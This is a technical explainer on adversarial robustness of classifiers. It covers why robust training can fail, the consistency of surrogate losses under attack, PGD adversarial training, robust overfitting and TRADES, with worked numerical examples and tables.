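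Ordinary logistic regression on the same points gives w ≈ 0.14. It gets the two outliers wrong and the other eighteen right, and a shift of 0.5 doesn't move any of those eighteen across the boundary at zero. Its robust error is therefore 10%, the lowest that any linear classifier can achieve on these data. The classifier with w = 0 scores every input zero, so it gets half of the examples wrong even if ties count as +1.

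| | Ordinary training, w ≈ 0.14 | Robust training, w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average logistic loss | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Average robust logistic loss | 0.718 | 0.693 |
| Robust error | 10% | at least 50% |

The outlier causes the failure because the logistic loss penalizes a mistake more the farther it is from the boundary, while the robust 0-1 loss counts the outlier as one error whether it is at −6 or at −0.6. Near w = 0, the nine ordinary positive examples pull the weight up and the outlier pulls it down, each in proportion to its distance from zero. Without an attack, the nine examples have a total pull of 9 and the outlier has a pull of 6. The attack moves all ten points by 0.5 in the harmful direction, which reduces the nine examples' total pull to 4.5 and increases the outlier's to 6.5.

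Training on these data gives w = 0 for every ε of at least 0.3, although sign(x) has a robust error of 10% for every ε below 1. An intercept wouldn't help, because the data are symmetric and the best intercept is zero. The linear classifier that minimises the robust logistic loss can therefore have a robust error far above the minimum. Calibration theory covers this kind of failure in general.

### Too few examples

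The 20-point example relies on outliers with misleading labels, but robust training can also do harm on data without label noise. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) consider data with d features. Only the first is informative, and it equals r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones. The other d − 1 features are independent normal noise. The attacker may change only the first feature, by less than r/2. This cannot change the feature's sign, so a classifier that predicts from that sign alone has zero robust error.

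When the number of training examples n is smaller than d − 1, the noise features can separate the training set by chance, with a margin of about √(d/n) if the noise has variance 1. The maximum-margin classifier uses both the informative first feature and the noise, and weights each by the margin it provides. Robust training at radius ε reduces the first feature's margin from r/2 to r/2 − ε but leaves that of the noise unchanged, so it shifts weight to the noise. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the robust error on new data therefore rises steadily with the training radius.

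One simulation by Clarysse and colleagues has d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12. The noise separates the training data with a margin of about 4.5, and the first feature separates it with a margin of 6. Ordinary training gives the first feature a weight about 1.34 times the length of the noise weights. Suppose the attacker's radius is 4.5. Robust training at that radius reduces the ratio to 0.34. On a new example, the attack reduces the first feature's margin from 6 to 1.5, so the feature contributes 2.0 standard deviations of the noise after ordinary training and 0.5 after robust training. Their formula then gives a robust error of about 2% for ordinary training and about 31% for robust training.

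The theorem also covers sufficiently small ℓ1 balls, because an ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, which is the informative one. It doesn't cover ℓ∞ balls, because an ℓ∞ attacker can also perturb all the noise features, and robust training would therefore penalise their weights too.

Experiments with neural networks show the same pattern for attacks that obscure the object in a picture. Clarysse and colleagues pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto other backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken only the bird. With fewer than 200 training images, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training, and with more images it gave a lower one. At 20 images, it slightly reduced how often an attack changed the prediction but increased the standard error by much more. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the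 attacker could black out any 2 × 2 block of pixels, searching more thoroughly for the worst block during training made the result worse.

With enough data, the harm can disappear in linear models too. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) study adversarial training with convex, decreasing losses, including the logistic loss. They prove that the robust error approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples per feature grows, provided the class means have length 1 and the ℓ2 attack radius is at most 1. Their simulations with ℓ∞ attacks and the hinge loss on normally distributed classes show the same trend. Such data contain no group of distant, mislabelled points like the two outliers above. Repeating the 20 points in that example a thousand times would still leave their average at 0.3 and the trained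 weight at zero.

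## Does minimising the robust logistic loss minimise the robust error?

Without an attacker, minimising the average logistic loss over all possible classifiers also minimises the standard error, whatever the data distribution. Under attack, this is true for some data distributions but not others. The theory assumes two classes, a known data distribution and an exact search of every perturbation ball, so it does not cover errors caused by too few examples or weak attacks.

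### Consistency and calibration

Training ideally produces a sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value. The surrogate is consistent for a data distribution if the target error of every such sequence also approaches its lowest possible value. A surrogate that is consistent for every distribution is simply called consistent.

Calibration is the same requirement at a single input x, with a fixed probability η that its label is +1. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that this amounts to consistency when all the data are at x. Consistency therefore implies calibration, but the converse need not hold.

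Without an attacker, the two properties are equivalent for continuous losses that depend only on the margin. The loss at x then depends only on the score at x, so one can choose the best score for each input separately. For the logistic loss, the expected loss at score s is

η ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − η) ln(1 + e^s),

which is lowest at s = ln(η/(1 − η)). If η = 0.8, the best score is 1.386 and the expected loss there is 0.500. A score of zero or less costs at least 0.693, so any score whose expected loss is within 0.19 of the minimum predicts the more probable label. The same argument works for every η except 1/2, although the gap narrows as η approaches 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both predictions are equally good.

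Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at margin zero. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 there, so it is consistent. A classifier's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest possible average, and its excess error is defined in the same way. Their results imply that, for the logistic loss, the excess error is at most √(2 × excess loss), so an excess loss of 0.005 allows an excess error of at most 10 percentage points.

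In this section, a score of zero counts as a prediction of −1. Earlier sections counted it as a mistake for either label, but Meunier and colleagues show that no convex loss is consistent under that rule, even without an attacker. If both labels are equally likely at an input, a convex loss is lowest at score zero, which the earlier rule counts as an error every time, while always predicting the same label is wrong only half the time.

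### A counterexample under attack

The robust loss at x depends on the scores throughout the ball around x, and the balls of different inputs can overlap. A score in the overlap that lowers the loss of one example may raise the loss of another, so we can no longer choose the best score for each input separately.

Meunier and colleagues found a counterexample with a single input that has each label half the time. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts it to data spread over a ball, and Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds gives a version in which the ball has radius ε. Both classes are equally common and spread evenly over this ball, so the input gives no information about the label. The classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n.

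Every input in the ball is within ε of the centre. An attacker can therefore move any positive example to the centre, where the classifier predicts −1. A negative example is already at a point with a positive score, or can move to one. All the worst-case margins are −1/n, so the robust error is 100% for every n. The average robust logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(1/n)), which approaches ln 2:

| Classifier | Average robust logistic loss | Robust error |
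|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1.313 | 100% |
| n = 10 | 0.744 | 100% |
| n = 100 | 0.698 | 100% |
| n = 1,000 | 0.694 | 100% |
| score 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |

No classifier can have an average robust logistic loss below ln 2 on these data. Because the labels are equally likely, the ordinary logistic loss averaged over them is at least ln 2 at every input, and an attack can only increase it. The sequence therefore minimises the robust logistic loss, but its robust error stays at 100%, while a constant classifier's is 50%. The earlier bound with ln 2 still holds, but it only limits the robust error to slightly more than 100%.

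A continuous score that rises from −1/n at the centre to 1/n a short distance away has the same worst-case margins, so the jump at the centre isn't essential. Comparing only exact minimisers would miss the problem, because the score that is zero everywhere minimises both losses. Frank and Niles-Weed emphasise that comparing minimisers is enough without an attacker, but under attack one also has to examine the sequences that approach them.

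The logistic loss is continuous, so scores of 1/n and −1/n have almost the same logistic loss when n is large. But they give opposite predictions, so the 0-1 loss is 0 for one and 1 for the other. If both scores occur in the same perturbation ball, an attacker can make the prediction wrong, and the robust 0-1 loss is 1.

### Losses that are consistent for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only way consistency can fail. They consider continuous, non-negative losses φ that never increase with the margin and approach zero as the margin grows. Such a loss is consistent under attack for every data distribution exactly when

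the infimum of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 over all a is less than φ(0).

The left-hand side is the lowest expected loss at an input whose labels are equally likely. The criterion therefore requires that, at such an input, some nonzero score have a lower expected loss than a score of zero.

No convex loss satisfies it. Convexity means that the loss at the midpoint of two margins is at most the average of the losses at those margins. The midpoint of a and −a is zero, so

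(φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 ≥ φ(0) for every a.

The average logistic loss is 0.693 at a = 0, 0.813 at a = 1 and 1.127 at a = 2. It increases as the score moves away from zero, even though neither label is a better prediction than the other.

Two non-convex losses do satisfy the criterion. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there:

ρ-margin loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)).

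The shifted sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) for some τ > 0.

| Loss | φ(0) | Infimum of (φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693, at a = 0 | no |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1, at a = 0 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5, at every a | no |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5, at a = ρ and beyond | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5, approached as a grows | yes |

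A non-convex loss isn't necessarily calibrated under attack, as the ordinary sigmoid loss shows. Its graph is symmetric about the point (0, φ(0)), so when the labels are equally likely, every score has the same expected loss and minimising that loss doesn't move scores away from zero. Shifting the graph to the right by τ raises φ(0) and leaves the limits unchanged. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated under attack and conjectured that they are also consistent, which Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed.

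On the counterexample, the classifiers with scores ±1/n have an average ρ-margin loss of 1, because every worst-case margin is negative. A constant score of ρ has a loss of 0 on the positive examples and 1 on the negative ones, for an average of 0.5. Minimising this loss therefore rules out the classifiers with 100% robust error.

The general proof replaces the attacker with one who must move the examples before seeing the classifier. This attacker moves each example by at most ε and chooses the new positions that make the lowest achievable ordinary loss as high as possible. By a minimax theorem, this lowest loss equals the lowest robust loss on the original data. We call the moved data the optimally attacked data and write η* for the probability of the label +1 at each of its points.

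A sequence of classifiers that minimises the robust surrogate loss must then also minimise the ordinary surrogate loss on the optimally attacked data, and the largest loss in each example's ball must approach the loss at the point where the optimal attack put that example. If φ meets the criterion, any score in some interval around zero gives a loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum, whatever η* is. The scores on the attacked data must therefore leave that interval. Once they are a fixed distance from zero, two points with almost the same loss also have the same predicted label, so the attacker gains nothing in the limit by deviating from the optimal attack, and the robust error approaches its minimum.

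These losses are harder to minimise than the logistic loss because examples that the classifier gets badly wrong contribute little or nothing to the gradient. At a margin of −5, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.99, the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a slope of −0.0025, and the ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero.

### When the classifier must belong to a restricted class

The criterion assumes that training can choose any measurable score function. Linear classifiers and networks of fixed size can represent only some of these functions, so results for such classes need separate proofs.

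Bao and colleagues found that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss within the class of linear classifiers whose weights have Euclidean length 1. Their paper has to be read with its corrigendum. Awasthi and colleagues showed that a claim in the original paper about consistency was inaccurate, because calibration does not guarantee consistency under attack. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous surrogate is consistent for such restricted classes.

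That is compatible with the theorem about the ρ-margin loss, even though that loss is continuous. An original example shows why. Suppose 55% of the data are at (0.51, 0) and 45% are at (0, 2), all labelled +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, and the classifier is linear with no intercept and a weight vector of length 1. The classifier withstands the attack at the first point only if its first weight exceeds 0.98, which leaves less than 0.2 for the second weight. It withstands the attack at the second point only if the second weight exceeds 0.25. No classifier in the class can do both, so the lowest robust error is 45%.

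| Weights | Worst-case margins | Average robust ρ-margin loss, ρ = 1 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 and −0.5 | 0.9945 | 45% |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 | 55% |

The ρ-margin loss is lower for the worse classifier because a worst-case margin of 0.01 barely reduces the loss. Any continuous loss has this problem with margins near zero. If the weights could have any length, (100, 0) would raise the first margin from 0.01 to 1 and reduce the average loss to 0.45. An unrestricted classifier can always scale up its scores in this way, but fixing the length of the weights prevents it.

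The dispute is also partly about definitions. Meunier and colleagues object that both groups counted a zero score as an error for either label, which can make a loss appear inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the attacker. They also think it is too early to study consistency within restricted classes, because its connection with calibration is unclear there even without an attack. Frank and Niles-Weed, however, cite a 2023 paper by Mao and colleagues, which proves that the ρ-margin loss is consistent under attack for typical function classes.

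Restricting the choice of classifier can also make the logistic loss fail on data where it would otherwise succeed. In the 20-point example with two outliers, robust training of a linear classifier returned a weight of zero. The balls around the positive and negative points don't overlap, so an unrestricted classifier could bring both the robust logistic loss and the robust error to zero.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

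The criterion covers all distributions, so a loss that fails it may still be consistent for the data at hand. The counterexample, with two identical classes, is an unusual distribution. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that if the data have a probability density, the logistic loss is consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The same is true of every other convex loss that is consistent without an attacker.

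The usual notion of uniqueness, which treats two classifiers as the same if they disagree only on a set of probability zero, doesn't work for the robust error. Changing the prediction at a single point leaves the standard error unchanged, but can turn every example within ε of that point into a robust error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) therefore introduces a different notion. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers that predict +1 on regions A and B, respectively, are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains the overlap of A and B and lies inside their union also gives the lowest possible robust error when used as the +1 region. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

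Wherever two optimal classifiers disagree, one can mix their answers in any pattern without raising the robust error. Frank gives an example on a line with ε = 1/8. Negative examples make up 10% of the data and are spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4, with positive examples on both sides, out to −1 and 1. Always answering +1 gives a robust error of 10%, the lowest possible. A classifier may also answer −1 at any set of points between −1/8 and 1/8. No positive example can reach those points, and almost every negative example can still move to a point where the answer is +1, so the robust error stays at 10%.

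In the counterexample, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, with a robust error of 50%. A classifier that answers −1 only at the centre lies between them, but its robust error is 100%.

Frank also proves that, for data with a density, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when the points with η* = 1/2 have total probability zero after an optimal attack. This explains the connection with convex losses. Minimising the logistic loss moves the score away from zero and towards the correct side wherever η* differs from 1/2. Where η* equals 1/2, the best score is zero, and scores of 1/n and −1/n in an arbitrary pattern barely increase the loss when n is large. When uniqueness fails, some pattern of signs at these points has a higher robust error than the minimum, and a sequence of classifiers can follow that pattern while its scores there shrink to zero.

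### Checking the condition on a line

For one-dimensional data with a density, Frank shows that every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose regions for +1 and −1 are all intervals longer than 2ε. The densities must balance at each end of an interval, as they did at the straight boundary in an earlier section. If p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the positive and negative examples, a point a where the prediction changes from −1 to +1 must satisfy

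p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε),

provided the densities are continuous at those points. A similar equation holds where the prediction changes back. One can then list the candidates and compare their robust errors.

If two equally common classes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and −1, the only solution for the point a where the classifier changes its answer is a = 0, for every ε other than 1. When ε < 1, the classifier that changes its answer at 0 has a robust error below 50% (27.4% at ε = 0.4, for example), while the two constant classifiers have a robust error of 50%. The best classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy, so the logistic loss is consistent for these values of ε.

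Once ε reaches 1, the attacker can move the class means together, and both constant classifiers are optimal. A mixture of their answers can be much worse than either, so consistency fails. For two normal classes with equal variance, Frank finds that uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. Robust training of a linear classifier without an intercept starts to return zero weights at that same radius. If the classes have the same mean and different variances, uniqueness holds at every radius.

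Data without any label noise can still fail the condition. Suppose the positive examples lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and 0, with equal numbers of each and ε = 0.25. A boundary at zero has no standard error. Under attack, moving the boundary to t changes the two parts of the robust error by opposite amounts:

robust error = ½(0.25 + t) + ½(0.25 − t) = 0.25, for t between −0.25 and 0.25.

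All these boundaries are optimal, but mixing their answers gives worse results. The optimal attack moves the positive examples between 0 and 0.5 to the left by 0.25, and the negative examples between −0.5 and 0 to the right by 0.25. Half of the data then lie between −0.25 and 0.25, where both labels are equally likely.

A sequence of classifiers can now approach the minimum robust logistic loss without approaching the minimum robust error. Outside this middle region, the nth classifier's scores have the correct sign and become large as n grows. Inside it, the score is 1/n at the points −0.25 and 0 and −1/n everywhere else. The average robust logistic loss approaches its minimum of ½ ln 2, or about 0.347. But almost every example that can be perturbed into the middle region can reach a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 50%, twice the minimum.

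This failure depends on an exact balance between the classes. If 51% of the examples are positive, η* is 0.51 throughout the middle region, so the best choice there is +1 and the logistic loss is consistent. Frank observes that in the examples with unequal class sizes, uniqueness often fails only at a few values of ε. But in one example it fails at every positive ε, although the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. No general description of the distributions that satisfy the condition is known. In more than one dimension, there isn't even a general method for finding all the adversarial Bayes classifiers up to equivalence.

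Frank proves that the logistic loss is also consistent for data without a density if some optimal attack on the surrogate loss gives η* = 1/2 probability zero. This condition holds whenever the lowest possible robust error is zero, a case for which Meunier and colleagues had proved consistency directly.

### How quickly the robust error approaches its minimum

Consistency only describes what happens in the limit, so a classifier whose average robust logistic loss is close to the minimum can still have a large robust error. The logistic loss is consistent in the case with 51% positive examples, where scores close to zero in the middle region give an average robust logistic loss of 0.3466, about 0.0001 above the minimum. But if these scores have the same pattern of signs as before, the robust error is 50%, while the best classifier achieves 24.5%.

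The bounds in Frank's 2025 paper limit such gaps. The first bound uses a condition on label noise that Massart and Nédélec introduced in 2006 for learning without an attacker. It requires η to differ from 1/2 by at least some α > 0 at almost every input, so no label is close to random. Under attack, Frank requires this of η* on the optimally attacked data. Requiring it only of the original data isn't enough, because in the example with equal classes the original labels are certain but half of the attacked labels are pure chance.

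Write C(η) for the lowest expected surrogate loss at an input with label probability η. The bound is then

excess robust error ≤ 2.618 × excess robust surrogate loss / (φ(0) − C(1/2 − α)).

The factor 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is ln 2, and C(η) is the entropy of the label, −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η).

Frank illustrates the condition with inputs spread evenly over two intervals that are at least 2ε apart. The label +1 has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. The attacker cannot make the intervals touch, and leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack. So α = 1/4, and the denominator is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131. An excess robust logistic loss of 0.001 therefore allows at most 2 percentage points of excess robust error.

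The same formula holds with α = 0 for a loss that meets the criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed, so the bound applies to every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a simpler bound for the ρ-margin loss. The robust ρ-margin loss is never below the robust 0-1 loss, and its lowest average equals the lowest robust error. Subtracting this common minimum from both averages shows that the excess robust error is at most the excess robust ρ-margin loss.

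| Loss | Data | Largest excess robust error per unit of excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | any | 1 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | any | 11.3 |
| Logistic | lowest robust error is zero | 1.44 |
| Logistic | α = 1/4 after the attack | 20 |
| Logistic | α = 0.01 after the attack | about 13,000 |

The last row describes the example in which 51% of the data points are positive. The actual ratio there for the classifier with alternating signs is about 2,550, so the bound is roughly five times too high, but the actual ratio is still large. For small α, the denominator is approximately 2α², so halving α roughly quadruples the bound.

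Many distributions satisfy no such condition. The two normal distributions overlap, so η* takes values arbitrarily close to 1/2 even when uniqueness holds. For these cases, Frank proves a bound that depends on how much of the attacked data lies near η* = 1/2. Let H(z) be the smallest concave function that is never below the probability that η* is within z of 1/2. Let Λ be the excess error that the classical bound of Bartlett and colleagues would allow for one-sixth of the excess loss, which for the logistic loss is about √(excess loss/3) when the excess is small. Then

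excess robust error ≤ 6Λ + 6 min(1, √(−2e·H(Λ)·ln(2H(Λ)))).

As the excess loss shrinks, Λ and H(Λ) both go to zero, and so does the whole bound.

However, it shrinks extremely slowly. For example, if two normal classes have variance 1 and means 1.4 apart, and ε = 0.2, Frank's estimate for this kind of data gives H(z) ≤ 16z. To guarantee a robust error within 10 percentage points of the minimum, the average robust logistic loss would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of its own minimum, far closer than training could achieve or anyone could measure. Frank thinks one of the factors of six is probably an artefact of the proof and leaves open whether the bounds are the best possible. The result establishes that the robust error converges, but it isn't useful as a numerical guarantee.

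These bounds all cover the worst classifier with a given excess loss. The bad classifiers make the opposite prediction at isolated points, and the theory doesn't imply that gradient descent on a neural network would produce them. The inconsistency of the logistic loss may also matter less for image data than the counterexample suggests. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, as Yang and others believe is common, the logistic loss is consistent, so a high robust error must come from the limits of the network, the number of training examples or the training procedure.

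## How is a neural network trained on the robust cross-entropy, and what robust error results?

Searching a perturbation ball exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so researchers train with an approximate search and then measure the robust error. The standard procedure is adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented as an attempt to solve one problem:

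minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + r, y), where the maximum is over ‖r‖p ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the cross-entropy.

### One round of training

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, also use. Training takes a small batch of images at a time and does the following for each image:

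1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each of the 3,072 colour values.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the colour values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
3. Return any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has moved ten times.
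5. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, with the original label.

The weights then move a small distance against the average of these last gradients. A colour value that starts at one limit can reach the opposite limit in eight steps, so ten steps are enough to cross the ball. Each step needs one forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

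Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the random starting point. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at points far apart in the ball, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other gradient-based method would find much larger losses, although they accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. Such a search can fall far short of the maximum on the Max-Cut networks described earlier, but those networks were built to be difficult.

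### Why the perturbed image can be held fixed

When the weights change, the worst point of the ball usually moves too. The weight update ignores this and treats the perturbed image as fixed. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, justifies doing so under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss in the ball, and suppose that a single perturbation r* attains it. If the loss is smooth in the weights, then

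gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x + r*, y) with respect to θ, with r* held fixed.

At any other weights θ′, the perturbation r* is still in the ball, so the largest loss φ(θ′) is at least L(θ′, x + r*, y). The difference φ(θ′) − L(θ′, x + r*, y) is therefore never negative, and it is zero at θ′ = θ. A differentiable function has zero slope at its minimum, so the two gradients are equal at θ.

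If several perturbations tie for the largest loss, the slope of φ in any direction is the largest of the loss's slopes in that direction at the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the robust loss, whatever the step size.

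When several perturbed inputs tie for the worst case, a gradient step computed at only one of them can lower the worst-case margin. Take a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and no intercept, the input (0.3, 0.3) with label +1, and an ℓ1 attacker with ε = 0.5. The margin is 0.6, and the attacker can lower it to 0.1 by reducing either feature to −0.2. Suppose the search for the worst case returns (−0.2, 0.3). A gradient step adds a positive multiple t of this point to the weights, which become (1 − 0.2t, 1 + 0.3t). The second feature now has the larger weight, so the attacker switches to it, and the worst-case margin falls to 0.1 − 0.12t. Averaging the gradients at the two tied points would increase both weights equally and raise the worst-case margin.

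*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method proposed by Latorre and colleagues that also combines gradients. It takes a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. Early in training on CIFAR-10, robustness increased faster with this method than with PGD. However, Latorre and colleagues report that PGD still works better for networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the values inside a network, and that current theory can't explain why.

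Near-ties are probably common in neural networks, even if exact ties are rare, since PGD finds distant points with almost the same loss. A weight update of ordinary size could then have the same effect as in the linear example.

### What an approximate search costs

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the largest loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that the gradient is still useful because a local maximum is the largest loss an attacker could reach within a smaller region around it. Training then lowers the loss in that region but may leave a larger loss elsewhere in the ball.

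ReLUs also violate the theorem's smoothness condition. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version that allows ReLUs but still requires at least one exact maximiser. The paper gives an example in which a suboptimal point has a zero gradient, so training would stop even though the robust loss could still fall.

A missed error also has too little influence on training, because the gradient of the logistic loss contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. In the earlier example with a square graph, the search stopped at a margin of 1.5 instead of −0.5, so this factor is 0.18 instead of 0.62. The example would therefore affect the network's weights less than a third as much as it should, and its gradient would be computed at the wrong point.

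### Training with a single step

Training takes much less computation if the attack makes a single step of length ε from the original image, as in the panda example. Each round then needs about two passes through the network instead of eleven. Mądry and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using seven steps for PGD training. For their larger network, the accuracies were:

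| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained with single steps classifies images altered by a one-step attack more accurately than unaltered ones, but it misclassifies every image under PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that one-step attacks produce such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. The one-step attack moves almost every colour value up or down by exactly 8/255, so the network can have a low loss at one corner of the ball and still be wrong elsewhere in it. The average loss at the one-step examples therefore gives no upper bound on the robust error.

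At smaller radii, the loss is often nearly linear within the ball, so a single step ends close to where PGD would, and one-step training can work. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter observed a form of overfitting specific to one-step training and named it "catastrophic overfitting".

### The first robust networks

The PGD-trained network in the table has a robust error of at least 54.2%. Mądry and colleagues obtained much lower errors on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Their network's error was 1.2% on unaltered digits, 6.8% under a 40-step attack from one starting point, and 10.7% under a 100-step attack from 20 starting points. The error rose from 6.8% to 10.7% only because the second search was more thorough.

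The MNIST network is partly robust because the digits' pixels are mostly close to black or white. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer are active, and each compares single pixels with a threshold. Changes to pixels well below the threshold do not affect the next layer. Mądry and colleagues tried building such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD could fool these networks on every test image.

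Robust training also needs larger networks than ordinary training. Small MNIST networks that could learn to recognise unaltered digits gave every input the same label when trained against PGD. The linear classifiers with zero weights failed in the same way. The robust cross-entropy on the training data fell as the networks grew.

### Robust overfitting

A low robust cross-entropy on training images doesn't guarantee a low one on new images. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the robust error on test images throughout training. They reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. The robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period, the robust loss kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. They call this robust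 overfitting. Ordinary networks, by contrast, usually keep improving on test images when trained for as long as possible.

The effect also appears on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). The robust test errors under ℓ∞ attacks were:

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
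| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The surrogate loss and the robust error both get worse on the test images. Robust overfitting is therefore a gap between training and test performance, and even a network trained on a surrogate that is consistent under attack could overfit.

Rice and colleagues examined several possible causes of this overfitting. The sudden reduction in the learning rate doesn't fully explain it, because more gradual schedules also led to overfitting and never reached as low an error. Network size doesn't fully explain it either. Very wide networks had lower robust test errors than moderately wide ones, both at their best and at the end of training, but at every width the final error was still higher than the best.

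Standard remedies for overfitting helped only partly. Stopping the training of a smaller network when its error on 1,000 held-out images was lowest gave a robust test error of 46.9%. Trained to the end, the same network reached 48.8% with cutout, which hides part of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the weights gave 53.0% and 55.2%.

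The largest improvement came when Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Late in training, the robust test error fluctuated around 47.1% instead of rising steadily, and the best version of the network reached 40.2%. This supports the view that the training set is too small for robust learning, as does the earlier result that the robust error of some linear problems shrinks only like d/n. Labels that are wrong for parts of their balls may also contribute, since a network can fit them only by memorising them. Rice and colleagues conclude that neither classical statistics nor current theory of deep learning fully explains the effect.

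### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues designed to balance standard error against boundary error, minimises the average of

φ(y·f(x)) + max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ), where the maximum is over ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε.

Here φ is the logistic loss divided by ln 2, so that φ(0) = 1. The first term is the ordinary loss at the unaltered input. The second compares the scores at x′ and x and doesn't use the label. If the two scores have opposite signs, their product is negative and the loss is above 1.

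TRADES differs from the plain robust loss on inputs that the network already misclassifies. If the label is +1 and the score at x is −1, the plain loss pushes the score up at the worst point of the ball. The second term of TRADES favours a negative score there, so that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and only the first term pushes the prediction towards the correct label.

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is very large, the second term is close to 1 whatever the scores are, so the network trains almost as it would on the ordinary loss. When λ is very small, any change of sign within a ball is heavily penalized, and in the example with alternating stripes the solution tends towards a classifier that always outputs +1.

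Zhang and colleagues derive the method from an upper bound:

robust error − lowest standard error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess logistic loss) + average of max φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ).

The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess logistic loss into an upper bound on excess standard error, as in the work of Bartlett and colleagues. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error, because any input whose prediction changes within its ball contributes at least 1 to that term. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the two sides of the inequality are almost equal for some distributions and classifiers.

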